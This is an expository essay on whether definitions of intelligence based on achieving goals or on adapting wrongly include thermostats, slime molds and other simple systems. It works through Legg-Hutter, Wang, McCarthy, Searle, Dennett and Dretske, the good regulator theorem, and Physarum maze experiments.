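# Whether Thermostats, Evolution, Slime Molds and Markets Count as Intelligent

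## The definitions in question and the cases that test them

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but many definitions proposed by psychologists and computer scientists describe it as either an ability to achieve goals or an ability to adapt to an environment. Neither description mentions brains, thought or life, which suits researchers who want a single notion for people, animals and machines. But read literally, the definitions also seem to fit a thermostat, a slime mold, a plant, an ant colony, a market and natural selection. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these things are intelligent and, if they are not, what is wrong with the definitions.

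### Definitions by goals

On a goal-achievement definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it can reach goals, usually across many environments. The best-known example is in *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for common features, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

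In their setup, each time an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Since different environments reward different things, one can pose almost any task by choosing the right environment. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a player who tracks the results and adjusts the guess may do better.

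An agent's intelligence is its performance over all such environments, added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. Mathematically it is only a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
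- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth.
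- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and a finite total cannot be divided equally among them. Giving simpler environments more weight is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Exact scores can't be calculated, because no program can compute $K$ in general, but some rankings are easy to work out. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A very basic learning program scores higher than Deep Blue by keeping a table of the rewards that followed each action and mostly repeating the actions that brought the highest rewards. Legg and Hutter offer the formula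 as a definition and leave the design of a practical test to later work.

The formula doesn't refer to what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block had objected to behavioral definitions of intelligence in 1981 by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent if it really did perform well across a huge range of environments, regardless of how it did so. The formula also has no lower cutoff. Any rule from inputs to outputs gets a score, even a rule that always returns the same action, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. The same setup with the terms renamed describes the controllers studied in control theory, as Legg and Hutter point out, and a thermostat is one of these controllers.

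A system's ranking also depends on who decides what counts as reward. A game's rules define the reward, but in nature an observer has to say what the goal is, and that choice can change the ranking completely. In a passage on testing animals, Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### Definitions by adaptation

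Psychologists have long preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment, especially a changing one. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* traces this idea from a 1921 symposium of psychologists through a later symposium to a public statement with 52 signatories. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, the psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019) thinks adaptation is the one thing almost all definitions have in common.

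In biology, "adaptation" can mean that a species comes to fit its surroundings through natural selection over many generations, while in psychology it usually means that an individual adjusts during its own life. This difference creates a problem for Sternberg, who wants a definition of intelligence with a biological basis. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, so they are very well adapted as a species, yet hardly anyone would rank them among the more intelligent animals. Sternberg therefore broadens "adaptation" to include changing one's surroundings and finding new ones, which cockroaches can do only to a limited extent.

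In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence more strictly, as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system does not already have a procedure that solves its problem perfectly. Resources are insufficient when it has such a procedure but lacks the time or memory to run it. Wang therefore requires the system to be finite, with a roughly constant capacity for processing information; to work in real time, where new tasks can arise at any moment and a late answer loses value; and to be open, unable to refuse a task because its content is unfamiliar. Adaptation, for Wang, means using past experience to deal with new situations within the lifetime of a single system. That excludes the evolution of a species, in which variations arise without regard to experience and selection sorts them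 afterwards.

The two families of definition classify most people and most animals the same way, but differ on fixed skills and failed efforts. A player who guesses "one" every time when asked how many heads two fair coins will show does as well as anyone can, and learns nothing. A player who studies past tosses for a pattern has adapted in Wang's sense, even though the pattern may change and the player may lose, because Wang judges an adjustment by the experience behind it and not by its success. For him the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, recommends giving task success somewhat more weight, as people do when they speak of intelligent animals or human experts. Legg and Hutter also set no limit on the time or memory an agent may use, whereas scarcity of both is central to Wang's account.

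A definition can also combine these families. Wang's textbook *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes intelligence as both an experience-driven form of adaptation and an ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

### The test cases

A thermostat works by feedback control, measuring the gap between the actual and set temperatures and switching the heating to reduce it. The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no neurons that can connect food sources in a maze by a short route. Plants change their shape to suit conditions. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (Trewavas, 2026) describes experiments by the botanist Sonia Sultan in which *Polygonum* seedlings grew far more root in dry soil and much larger leaves in shade. An ant colony can settle on a short path to food although no ant has compared the paths. In a market, prices can move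 toward the level at which supply meets demand although no trader knows what all the others would pay. Natural selection produced eyes and wings by preserving the variants that left more offspring in each generation.

These cases differ in kind. The slime mold and the plant are organisms, and the thermostat is a device built for a purpose. The colony and the market have members that may themselves be intelligent, so the question is whether the group is intelligent. Natural selection is an optimization process rather than an object. An optimization process is any process that reliably pushes a situation toward outcomes that rank high on some measure, whether or not a mind is behind it. It is unclear what the agent would be in the case of natural selection.

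### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty takes the form of four claims, each of which has something going for it:

1. Being able to achieve goals, or to adapt to an environment, is enough to make a system intelligent.
2. The thermostat, the slime mold and the rest can do this.
3. They are not intelligent.
4. Machines can be intelligent, by the same definition.

If the ability is enough for intelligence and these systems have it, then they are intelligent, which contradicts the claim that they are not. That contradiction doesn't depend on the fourth claim, that a machine could be intelligent. The fourth claim matters because it rules out the easiest fix, adding "and has a brain" to the definition. Few AI researchers would want to give it up. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that existing systems already qualify. Marcus,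 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. But the fourth claim requires only that a machine could be intelligent, and a definition that required a brain or biology would exclude that possibility without argument.

The denial that thermostats and slime molds are intelligent rests mainly on how people ordinarily use the word. To consider how much weight ordinary usage should have, Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one. For example, "fish" once included whales, until zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded them. A replacement may depart from common usage when science gains by it, provided it still fits most of the old cases. By that standard,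 a definition could count slime molds as intelligent, but one that included nearly everything would need a very strong justification.

One response is to accept that these cases count as intelligent. Trewavas does so for plants and goes further, writing, "Life itself is intelligent." *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes a similar position, acknowledging that it may blur the boundary between intelligence and life but considering the merger useful. The standard objection, which Wang shares, is that such a broad concept becomes trivial.

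One can instead deny that the cases meet the definition. A thermostat handles one task in one kind of environment, which is hardly the "wide range" that Legg and Hutter had in mind. This reply is harder to apply to the slime mold, because its range has to be determined by experiment.

Another option is to add a condition. To exclude crystals, hurricanes and flames, *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) requires internal structure that helps a system predict and control what matters to its survival or its goals. Any such condition must also be checked against AI, in case it excludes more than its author intended.

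Finally, one can treat intelligence as a matter of degree. The Legg-Hutter formula does this, and *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuous passage from chemistry to psychology. A scale alone does not settle whether the systems with the lowest scores count as intelligent. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) distinguishes a liberal view, on which most or all organisms and artificial systems are at least slightly intelligent, from a conservative view, which sets a vague threshold for intelligence. He prefers the conservative view, for a reason that depends on separating intelligence from cognition.

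### Intelligence, cognition, agency and consciousness

Cognition here means the processes by which a system takes in, stores and uses information to guide what it does. It is broader than intelligence, since it includes rigid habits and inborn perceptual biases, which cognitive scientists study without having to call them intelligent. Coelho Mollo defines intelligence by behavior instead. A system is intelligent if it often enough behaves in ways that suit many circumstances, change when circumstances change, serve its goals and draw on its past. If bacteria turn out to process information in the right way, they have cognition, and he sees little to gain from also calling them slightly intelligent. He leaves open whether bacteria and plants could meet his definition of intelligence.

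An agent is a system whose behavior is explained by goals it pursues. In the Legg-Hutter formula, the term is broader and covers any rule for choosing actions. Someone may grant that a thermostat is an agent in this mathematical sense and still insist that the goal belongs to the person who set the dial. Agency and intelligence can also differ in amount, since a system might pursue a goal of its own very stupidly.

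Consciousness, meaning having experiences, is not at issue here. A person can hold that an ant colony solves problems intelligently without supposing that it feels anything, and Trewavas states that the purposes he ascribes to plants imply no conscious control. Legg and Hutter set consciousness aside because it would affect their measure only if it affected performance.

### What thought experiments, laboratory results and proofs can contribute

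A thought experiment tests a definition against an imagined case, such as Block's look-up table. It can show that a definition has a consequence its supporters had not noticed or did not want. But it relies on a judgment about the imagined case, and people may reasonably distrust their judgments about machines that could never exist. Coelho Mollo dismisses the look-up table on roughly these grounds. The thermostat avoids this objection because it is a real device.

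Laboratory results can help show whether a system does what a definition requires. Sultan compared her drought-stressed and shaded seedlings with others grown in good conditions, and the comparison supports the claim that plants adjust to their surroundings during their lives. Further experiments could establish whether a response depends on past experience or whether a simpler mechanism would produce it. These experiments cannot establish that adjusting is enough for intelligence, so two biologists may agree on every measurement and still disagree about what counts as intelligence.

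A mathematical proof shows what follows from stated assumptions. For example, it follows from Legg and Hutter's definitions that AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. Someone might similarly prove that equations for natural selection have the same form as equations for a kind of learning. That would settle the mathematics, but biologists would still have to find out how closely real populations obey the equations, and philosophers would still have to argue over whether a shared form makes natural selection a learner. Market simulations have a similar limitation. They show what would happen if traders followed certain rules, but researchers have to observe actual traders to find out whether they do.

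## The thermostat: arguments from the simplest case

The thermostat is useful for testing goal-achievement definitions because nobody disputes how it works. If two people disagree about whether it has a goal, they disagree about what a goal is. Engineers and philosophers have argued over this since the 1940s, though mostly about purpose or belief rather than intelligence. Their arguments still bear on intelligence, since a system with no goals can't be good at achieving them.

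### How the device works

A traditional household thermostat has a sensor, a dial and a switch. The sensor is a strip of two bonded metals. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. The position of the dial, called the set point, determines how far the strip must bend to open or close the switch. The switch controls a heater, which warms the air in the room, and the air warms the strip.

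Suppose the set point is 20 °C, with a margin of one degree either way. Let $T_t$ be the temperature at the strip at time $t$, and let $h_t$ be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Then:

$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_t \le 19 \\ 0 & \text{if } T_t \ge 21 \\ h_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a room at 17 °C, the thermostat turns the heater on and leaves it on until the temperature reaches 21 °C. It then keeps the heater off until the room cools to 19 °C. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so the thermostat stores one bit of information about its past. Without the gap between the two limits, it would switch the heater on and off constantly around 20 °C.

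The obvious candidate for a thermostat's goal is the set point, and for its belief, the bend of the strip. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer and the room returns to about 20 °C, whereas a heater on a timer would let the room go cold. In steady weather the two might behave identically for weeks. The different response to the open window is a reason to call the set point a goal, though a skeptic can answer that it is only the position of a dial, and that a person put it there.

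### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used this kind of self-correction to make purpose respectable in science. They counted behavior as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition. They called purposeful behavior "teleological" if the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the signal works against the error. Positive feedback adds to what is already happening, as in an electrical amplifier that returns part of its output as input.

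"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) gives a torpedo that steers toward its target as an example of a purposeful machine. It excludes clocks, which run in an orderly way but toward no particular final condition, and guns, which people can fire at random. It does not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat mostly fits its account. The complication is that purposeful behavior has to be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it. A thermostat supplies no heat, so the purpose would have to belong to the thermostat and heater together.

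The best evidence that this way of thinking was useful came from medicine. A machine that corrects its errors too strongly overshoots, overcorrects the other way, and swings more and more widely. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do something similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings further as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison supports the idea that people and machines can miss a goal for the same reason, but it doesn't show that the machine's goal is its own.

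The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition of purpose was much too broad. In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would count as behaving, since the 1943 paper defined behavior as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Nahas (2025) recounts two more of Taylor's examples in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on the history of these ideas. Rosenblueth and colleagues had called a roulette wheel purposeless, but on their definition, adding a weight to it would give it a purpose. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on January 1 would also have a purpose.

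Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he had objected to nearly everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they accepted the weighted roulette wheel as purposeful and put it with the compass needle in a new category of passive purposeful behavior. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagined a car chasing a man down a road to run him over, and asked how the analysis would change if mechanical sensors and controls, rather than a driver, steered the car.

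Taylor's roulette wheel and clock are good objections to the broad definition of purpose, but not to the narrower one. No error signal guides a broken clock. If someone moves its hands to three o'clock, they stay there. An error signal does guide a thermostat, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs a different argument. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that the critics had largely accepted the idea of feedback, but objected to the word "teleological" and to treating the object as a black box and identifying its purposes from outward behavior alone.

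The black-box method has trouble identifying a thermostat's goal, because the thermostat's behavior fits keeping a metal strip at a certain bend as well as it fits keeping the room near 20 °C. People prefer to describe the behavior in terms of the room because they live there. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas also discusses, distinguished serving a purpose from carrying one out. By that distinction, the thermostat only serves the householder's purpose.

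In 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already doubted that a thermostat has a purpose, because nothing in it corresponds to the difference between a means and an end. An animal that fails at something and tries another way keeps its end and changes its means, but a thermostat can only operate its one switch. Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* provisionally defines a purposeful action as one determined by its agreement with what the agent expects. Taylor came to hold that purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. If Perry and Taylor are right, we can't settle whether a thermostat has goals without asking whether it has beliefs.

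### McCarthy's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued that a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguishes when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or behavior, or repair or improve it.

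He writes $B(s,p)$ for the statement that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$, and lists criteria for judging any proposed $B$. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include some of their own obvious consequences. They should change in reasonable ways, for example through observation. If the machine also has goals, it should generally do what it believes will achieve them. An ascription is better if it explains the same behavior with fewer beliefs, so a stone gets none. The sentences belong to the observer's language, and the machine need not contain anything like them.

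McCarthy applies this to a thermostat with the one-degree margin described above. On his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and its only goal is for the room to be OK. These beliefs meet his criteria because they come from observation and lead to actions that serve the goal. The thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

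McCarthy admits that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest benefit, because anyone can understand a thermostat without mentioning belief. But the same description fits thermostats with different mechanisms, such as a metal strip or an electronic sensor, and it can help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; the downstairs controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

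In McCarthy's view, ascribing beliefs is most useful when people know very little about a system's structure. Even someone with a complete listing of a computer program usually can't observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it might take far too long. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) gives the example of an operating system that doesn't run a user's job, perhaps because it "thinks" the user's account is out of money. The user can act on that idea without knowing anything about the contents of the computer's memory. McCarthy chose the thermostat, by contrast, because its workings are plain. He compares a stone to the number zero and the thermostat to the number one, which people would hardly need a number system to understand but which any number system should include.

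### Searle's objection

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the paper famous for the Chinese room argument, Searle (1980) holds that the thermostat refutes this whole approach. He maintains that the study of the mind starts from facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He says he is asserting this without argument. He then asks what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, and concludes that the thermostat isn't a candidate for having them. On his account, only a machine with causal powers equivalent to a brain's could think.

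McCarthy answered in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that telephones, light switches and calculators all have beliefs. He argued that one should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a lit candle under the thermostat will fool it into "thinking" the room is too hot, so that it shuts the furnace down. The child already knows what it is to be fooled and can use that knowledge to predict what the furnace will do.

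Searle's unsupported assertion shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks a good theory can correct common opinion, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. But such a correction needs some benefit to justify it, and McCarthy weakens his position by claiming only a small one for thermostats. Searle's list of the ways people hold beliefs raises a more serious difficulty. A person's belief that the room is cold can combine with thousands of others, leading them to close a window, blame the landlord or put on a sweater, while the thermostat's supposed belief operates a switch. McCarthy would reply that a machine can have one mental quality without the rest, and he refuses in advance to consider objections of the form "unless it also does X".

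Even if McCarthy is right, it doesn't follow that thermostats are intelligent. He says that most machines that can solve problems seem to have beliefs, which is compatible with some machines having beliefs but very little intelligence.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) approaches belief through prediction. He describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one uses its physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

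Dennett's strategy of predicting behavior by attributing beliefs and desires works on people, most animals and chess computers. It also works on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He requires the strategy to yield many reliable predictions. Otherwise a lectern would qualify, since one could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to, even though everyone could predict that without the supposition.

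Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher sympathetic to Dennett, proposed a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food brings out something these cases have in common that a physiological description would leave out. In a thermostat, one mechanism is at work every time it "wants" more heat, so saying that it wants heat does not bring out any further common feature. Bennett gives a reason for treating animals and thermostats differently, whereas Searle only asserted that they differ. The reason is less convincing for thermostats as a class because, as McCarthy noted, they share no single mechanism.

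Dennett also saw that it is unclear what a simple thermostat's beliefs would be about. The same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank if someone connected it to a float and a valve. Its inner state would be the same, but "too cold" would now mean "too low". So the device has no concept of heat or a boiler, and its state amounts to little more than "too little of something".

Suppose an engineer gives the thermostat a camera that detects shivering, a microphone through which people can report that they are cold, enough geographical information to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to order fuel. Attaching this device to a water tank would take a major redesign, because so much of its organization depends on rooms, people and weather. Enriching its links to the world narrows what its states can be about. Dennett sees no particular point in this series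 at which the device begins to represent the world. Philosophers dispute whether attributions made from the intentional stance are objective, but it is an engineering fact that the simple thermostat is easier to reconnect to something else than the enriched one.

### Can a thermostat make a mistake?

Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it can misrepresent it. The bend of a metal strip seems to fail this requirement, because it always reflects the strip's actual temperature together with the properties of the metal. Consider three ways for the heating to go wrong in a cold room:

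- Someone holds a candle under the thermostat. Every part works normally, but the strip is hot and the heater stays off.
- The strip has aged and bends as if it were four degrees warmer than it is, so the heater switches off too early.
- Someone has cut the wires to the furnace. The strip bends correctly and the switch closes, but nothing happens.

Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) argues that something can be in error only if it has the function of indicating a certain condition and fails to do so. Smoke can be a natural sign of fire, but natural signs can't be false, so smoke from a theater's smoke machine isn't a sign of fire at all. People give instruments their functions, so a thermostat with an aged strip is in error only relative to its user's purposes.

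In the candle case, whether the strip has made a mistake depends even more on the user. It has made one only if its function is to indicate the temperature of the room, rather than of the air touching it. The electric blanket instructions that McCarthy quotes assume that the function is to indicate the room's temperature, since they warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot. But nothing in the control favors that reading. McCarthy would still say that a thermostat with cut wires knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps someone find the fault. On his description, the fault is in the connection, and the thermostat has no mistaken belief.

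Dretske wanted to find errors that don't depend on human purposes, so he considered certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down into oxygen-free water. Oxygen is poisonous to them, so a bar magnet that steers them up toward the surface can kill them. One could say that the bacterium's magnet then misrepresents the direction of safe water, or that it correctly indicates the direction of the local magnetic field, which is its only function. Natural selection can supply a function without a designer, but it leaves the same ambiguity about what that function is.

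Dretske's solution was to require that a system have more than one way of detecting a thing and be able to learn new ways. If an animal can recognize a predator by sight, smell or a sound it has learned to associate with it, the common factor is the predator rather than any one stimulus. Its mistakes are then much harder to reinterpret as accurate reports of something else. Dennett's enriched thermostat also has several sources of information, so it would be a better candidate for misrepresentation than the ordinary one, but Dretske would also require it to learn.

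Jerry Fodor drew a different line in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), between systems that respond only to properties that figure in scientific laws and systems that can also respond to other properties. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, responds to properties of the first kind, such as light intensity. A person can also respond to a shirt's being crumpled, though no law connects crumpled shirts as such to what people do. Fodor argued that responding to a property like this takes inference, and therefore mental representation. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so by this test it doesn't have mental representations either. The test doesn't exclude all machines. A program that sorts photographs of crumpled shirts from photographs of folded ones would at least be a candidate for having them.

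### The good regulator theorem

There is a theorem that might seem to show that a thermostat represents its surroundings after all. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setup, a system is in some state $s$, a regulator makes some response $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. The best regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation by entropy:

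$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response $r$ to a given state $s$ of the system, so that $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$.

Suppose that nights are either mild or cold, and a heater can run on low or high. Low on a mild night and high on a cold one both give a room temperature of 20 °C. High on a mild night gives 26 °C, and low on a cold night gives 14 °C. The best rule is to run the heater on low on mild nights and high on cold ones. The room is then always at 20 °C, so the entropy of its temperature is zero.

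The general proof starts with a regulator whose responses to the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. If it always chose a response leading to whichever of the two is more common overall, the common outcome would become more common and the rare one rarer, which lowers the entropy. So the best regulator never produces two different outcomes from the same state. It may still have several responses that lead to the same outcome, but keeping only one is simpler and doesn't change the outcomes.

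Here "model" means only the function $h$, which in the example pairs "mild" with "low" and "cold" with "high". The theorem doesn't require any part of the regulator to predict the weather or represent a room. If a house were so well insulated that low heat gave 20 °C every night, a heater stuck on low would be a perfect regulator, and its "model" would contain no information about the weather. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the outcome is desirable, so a regulator that always kept the room at 40 °C would score as well as one that always kept it at 20 °C.

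The theorem also fits thermostats poorly. A thermostat responds only after the room has become too cold or too hot, so the temperature keeps moving between its limits. Conant and Ashby considered this kind of control inferior because it can't remove the variation completely. Their ideal regulator responds to the cause of a disturbance, such as a cold night, before the room cools.

### What a minimal case can establish

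The thermostat example can show that a definition of intelligence based on feedback alone is broad, but not that it is wrong. Someone defending the definition can accept that thermostats are intelligent, as McCarthy accepted that they have beliefs.

The thermostat example can't refute the weaker claims that feedback is necessary for intelligence or is one ingredient of it. It also doesn't show that a system built from many feedback loops lacks intelligence, just as we can't tell whether a brain understands English from the fact that a single neuron doesn't.

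The thermostat also tests some definitions better than others. Pei Wang's definition excludes an ordinary thermostat because it responds to a cold room on its thousandth day exactly as it did on its first. Its one bit of memory holds only the last command, and its rule never improves. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't exclude it but would give it a low score, because opening and closing a switch at fixed temperatures would achieve little in most environments.

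A simple device is perhaps most useful when compared with slightly more capable ones. An engineer could build a thermostat that learns how long the house takes to warm up, another that checks one sensor against a second, and another that tries a different heater if the first fails. Someone who called only some of these intelligent would have to say which addition made the difference. Formal tests of agency, based on probabilities or causes, are meant to make such comparisons exact. All of this requires a wiring diagram, which nobody has for a slime mold, so biologists have had to find out by experiment what it can do.

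## Slime mold experiments on mazes, networks and choices

The slime mold *Physarum polycephalum* lives on the forest floor and feeds on bacteria, fungi and rotting plants. In its feeding stage, the plasmodium, its single cell contains millions of nuclei and can spread over 900 square centimeters, about one and a half sheets of letter paper. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews what biologists have learned about how the slime mold senses, moves and chooses.

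The cell is a network of tubes behind its advancing edge. Contractions that depend on the same proteins as human muscle drive fluid back and forth through the tubes in cycles of one to five minutes. Where the cell senses food, it pulses faster and softens, so fluid flows that way and the cell moves toward the food. Light and some salts have the opposite effect. Each pulsing region tends to pull its neighbors into its rhythm, so a stimulus at one end can affect the other. A piece cut from a plasmodium reorganizes into a complete one within minutes, so laboratories can easily produce as many as they need.

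### The maze

Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) made the slime mold famous with *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, a paper in *Nature* reporting that slime mold can find the shortest route between two points in a maze. They placed pieces of slime mold throughout a maze, and the pieces merged into one cell that filled every corridor. They then put food at the two exits. The parts of the cell in the dead ends shrank, and eventually a single tube connected the food by the shortest route, as their follow-up paper, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), describes. Most of the cell's body gathered on the food, where it could absorb nutrients.

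The maze had two forks, each with two branches of similar length, so it offered four routes. When Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007) simulated this maze in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding by true slime mold*, they made one branch 7% longer than the other at one fork and 5% longer at the other fork. Later accounts of the original result differ slightly. Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma (2011), in *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths*, write that the slime mold ended on the shortest path in every experiment, while Adamatzky (2016), in *Physical maze solvers*, describes the path as the shortest or near shortest. The difference matters to anyone who wants to credit the cell with finding an optimum.

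The *Nature* paper concluded that cellular materials can show "a primitive intelligence". One reason for caution is that the cell occupied the whole maze before the researchers added food. It only had to withdraw from the corridors it didn't need, whereas a rat has to explore a maze one corridor at a time and remember where it has been.

Reid still counts this as navigation. In the wild a plasmodium spreads out in search of food and then prunes itself to a few connections, which he compares to a robot building a map before it plans a route. But he points out that experimenters have never given a slime mold the same maze twice, so these experiments are no evidence of learning.

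In other maze experiments, the slime mold starts at one place and has to grow toward food at another. If the walls cut right through the agar, the jelly on which the cell crawls, chemicals from the food can spread only along the corridors. The cell follows the chemicals to their source, and Reid is not surprised that it takes the shortest path. The task is harder if the walls are thin plastic sheets lying on top of the agar, because the chemicals then spread underneath them in all directions and the cell sometimes has to turn away from the strongest signal to get around a wall.

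### How tubes can find a short route

Tero and colleagues explained the maze result with a model in which tubes thicken when a lot of fluid flows through them and otherwise waste away. In its simplest version, every tube obeys two equations:

$$Q = \frac{D}{L}\,(p_1 - p_2), \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = |Q| - D$$

- $Q$ is the flow of fluid through the tube.
- $D$ is the tube's conductivity, or how easily fluid passes through it. It increases with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide has 16 times the conductivity.
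- $L$ is the tube's length, which stays fixed.
- $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pressures at its two ends.

The first equation gives more flow to short, wide tubes. The second makes a tube's conductivity grow when the flow is larger than the conductivity and shrink when the flow is smaller. A dead end has no flow, because fluid that entered would have nowhere to go, so its conductivity decays toward zero. This happens early in all the simulations, as it does in the real maze.

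Suppose two tubes of lengths 1 and 2 connect the same two pieces of food. The total flow is 1 and each tube starts with a conductivity of 0.5. Since the tubes have the same pressure at each end, the flow divides in proportion to $D/L$, with 0.67 going through the short tube and 0.33 through the long one. The short tube's flow is greater than its conductivity, so it widens. The long tube's flow is less than its conductivity, so it narrows, which sends still more of the flow through the short one. Solving the equations gives these values:

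| Time | Conductivity, short tube | Conductivity, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The two tubes can't both survive. A surviving tube stops changing only when its flow equals its conductivity, which by the first equation requires the pressure difference to equal the tube's length. The tubes have the same pressure difference but different lengths, 1 and 2, so they can't both meet this condition.

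The tube model also accounts for an experiment, described by Reid, in which slime molds chose the shorter of two routes around a circular arena just as well in a larger arena as in a smaller one. They seemed to respond to the ratio of the lengths rather than the difference between them, as people often do when they compare weights or sounds. In the model, doubling both lengths doesn't change how the flow divides between the routes, so the same pattern appears without anything in the cell measuring a ratio.

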